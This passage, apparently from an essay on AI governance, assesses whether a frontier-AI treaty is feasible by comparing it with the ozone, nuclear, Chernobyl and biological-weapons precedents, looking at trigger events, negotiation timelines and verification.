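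Governments kept the cryptography findings secret among allies. That is reasonable while the weaknesses can still be exploited, but it makes the findings a poor basis for a treaty. British scientists published their evidence of the ozone hole, so any government could examine it. China has no comparable way to judge the cryptography findings, and it may see them mainly as proof that American AI threatens China's security.

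Chernobyl's most important effect in 1986 was to leave people in many countries fearing for their own health. Neither the break-in nor the cryptography findings did that, so the trigger condition has not been met so far, though the cryptography findings are too recent for anyone to know how governments will respond. Leicht warns that each new advance may also make a wake-up call less likely, because officials get used to the advances.

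### Treaties take years

The American aerosol ban came nine years before the Montreal Protocol. If an AI treaty took as long after California's law of September 2025, governments would agree on it in 2034. If it took five years, as the missile regime did, they would agree on it in 2030.

Models are changing much faster than that. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024 AI systems could reproduce about 20 per cent of the results in a set of research papers. Fifteen months later, about as long as California's law has existed, they scored close to the maximum on the same test.

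The speed of AI development makes it harder to settle what a treaty is about. Leicht gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which began as technical legislation on a minor subject. Once AI became politically important, senior leaders reopened compromises that their officials had reached, and the law almost failed. In 2023, Trager and colleagues hoped that governments could agree on the structure of the international organisation they proposed within six months of a global summit. The first AI summit took place that November, and no such organisation exists.

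Governments can move quickly when the text is short and the duties are light. They adopted the two nuclear accident conventions five months after Chernobyl, drawing on existing guidelines. The tanker talks of 1973 took place the year after Congress set its deadline, but negotiators were revising rules that dated back to 1954. For frontier AI, they would have a few domestic laws to copy and no comparable international guidelines on incidents. The time condition fails for a detailed treaty on model development. It could hold for a narrow agreement on warnings, if someone drafts one before it is needed.

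### What comparisons with older technologies can support

Most studies that apply older cases to AI look to nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviewed 43 of them. Common objections to an "IAEA for AI" are that inspectors cannot track software as they track uranium, that private companies lead the field, and that governments do not agree on the danger. The review argues that an analogy can still supply useful concepts, warn against past mistakes and make ambitious proposals respectable.

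That defence is sound, but none of those uses can show how likely a treaty is. The review also puts domestic safety regulation and international agreements in separate groups, so it offers little on how domestic regulation leads to international agreement. Its most relevant warning is the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could make the same objection to a scheme that certified countries by standards written in California and withheld chips from countries without certification.

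Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied five arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sensitive exports. They conclude that verification is essential, partly because the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme under a treaty without inspections. This is good evidence about how agreements fail after governments sign them, but weaker evidence about how governments reach them, because all five arrangements exist and governments agreed to the biological weapons treaty without the verification they recommend.

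In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, corrects two common simplifications. The bombing of Hiroshima did not simply persuade leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and building the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade after the war. Nuclear technology also came without a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Governments negotiated that line and adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable. The lack of an obvious line for AI is therefore less of an obstacle than critics of the analogy suggest.

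The ozone and climate cases are useful for designing a treaty. The Montreal Protocol penalized countries that stayed out, while the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice without a penalty. But a kilogram of CFC-12 does the same damage whoever makes it and whenever, whereas the danger from a model trained with 10²⁵ operations depends on the methods of the day. A limit on training computation copied from the Protocol would therefore weaken every year as methods improve.

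Vermeer lets the choice of precedent depend on how AI develops, which is more useful than arguing for one analogy. If developers can train dangerous models with ever less computation, AI becomes less like nuclear technology and more like genetic engineering. But the laboratory guidelines for genetic engineering spread largely because public funders could withdraw funding, and no funder has that power over the companies that build frontier AI.
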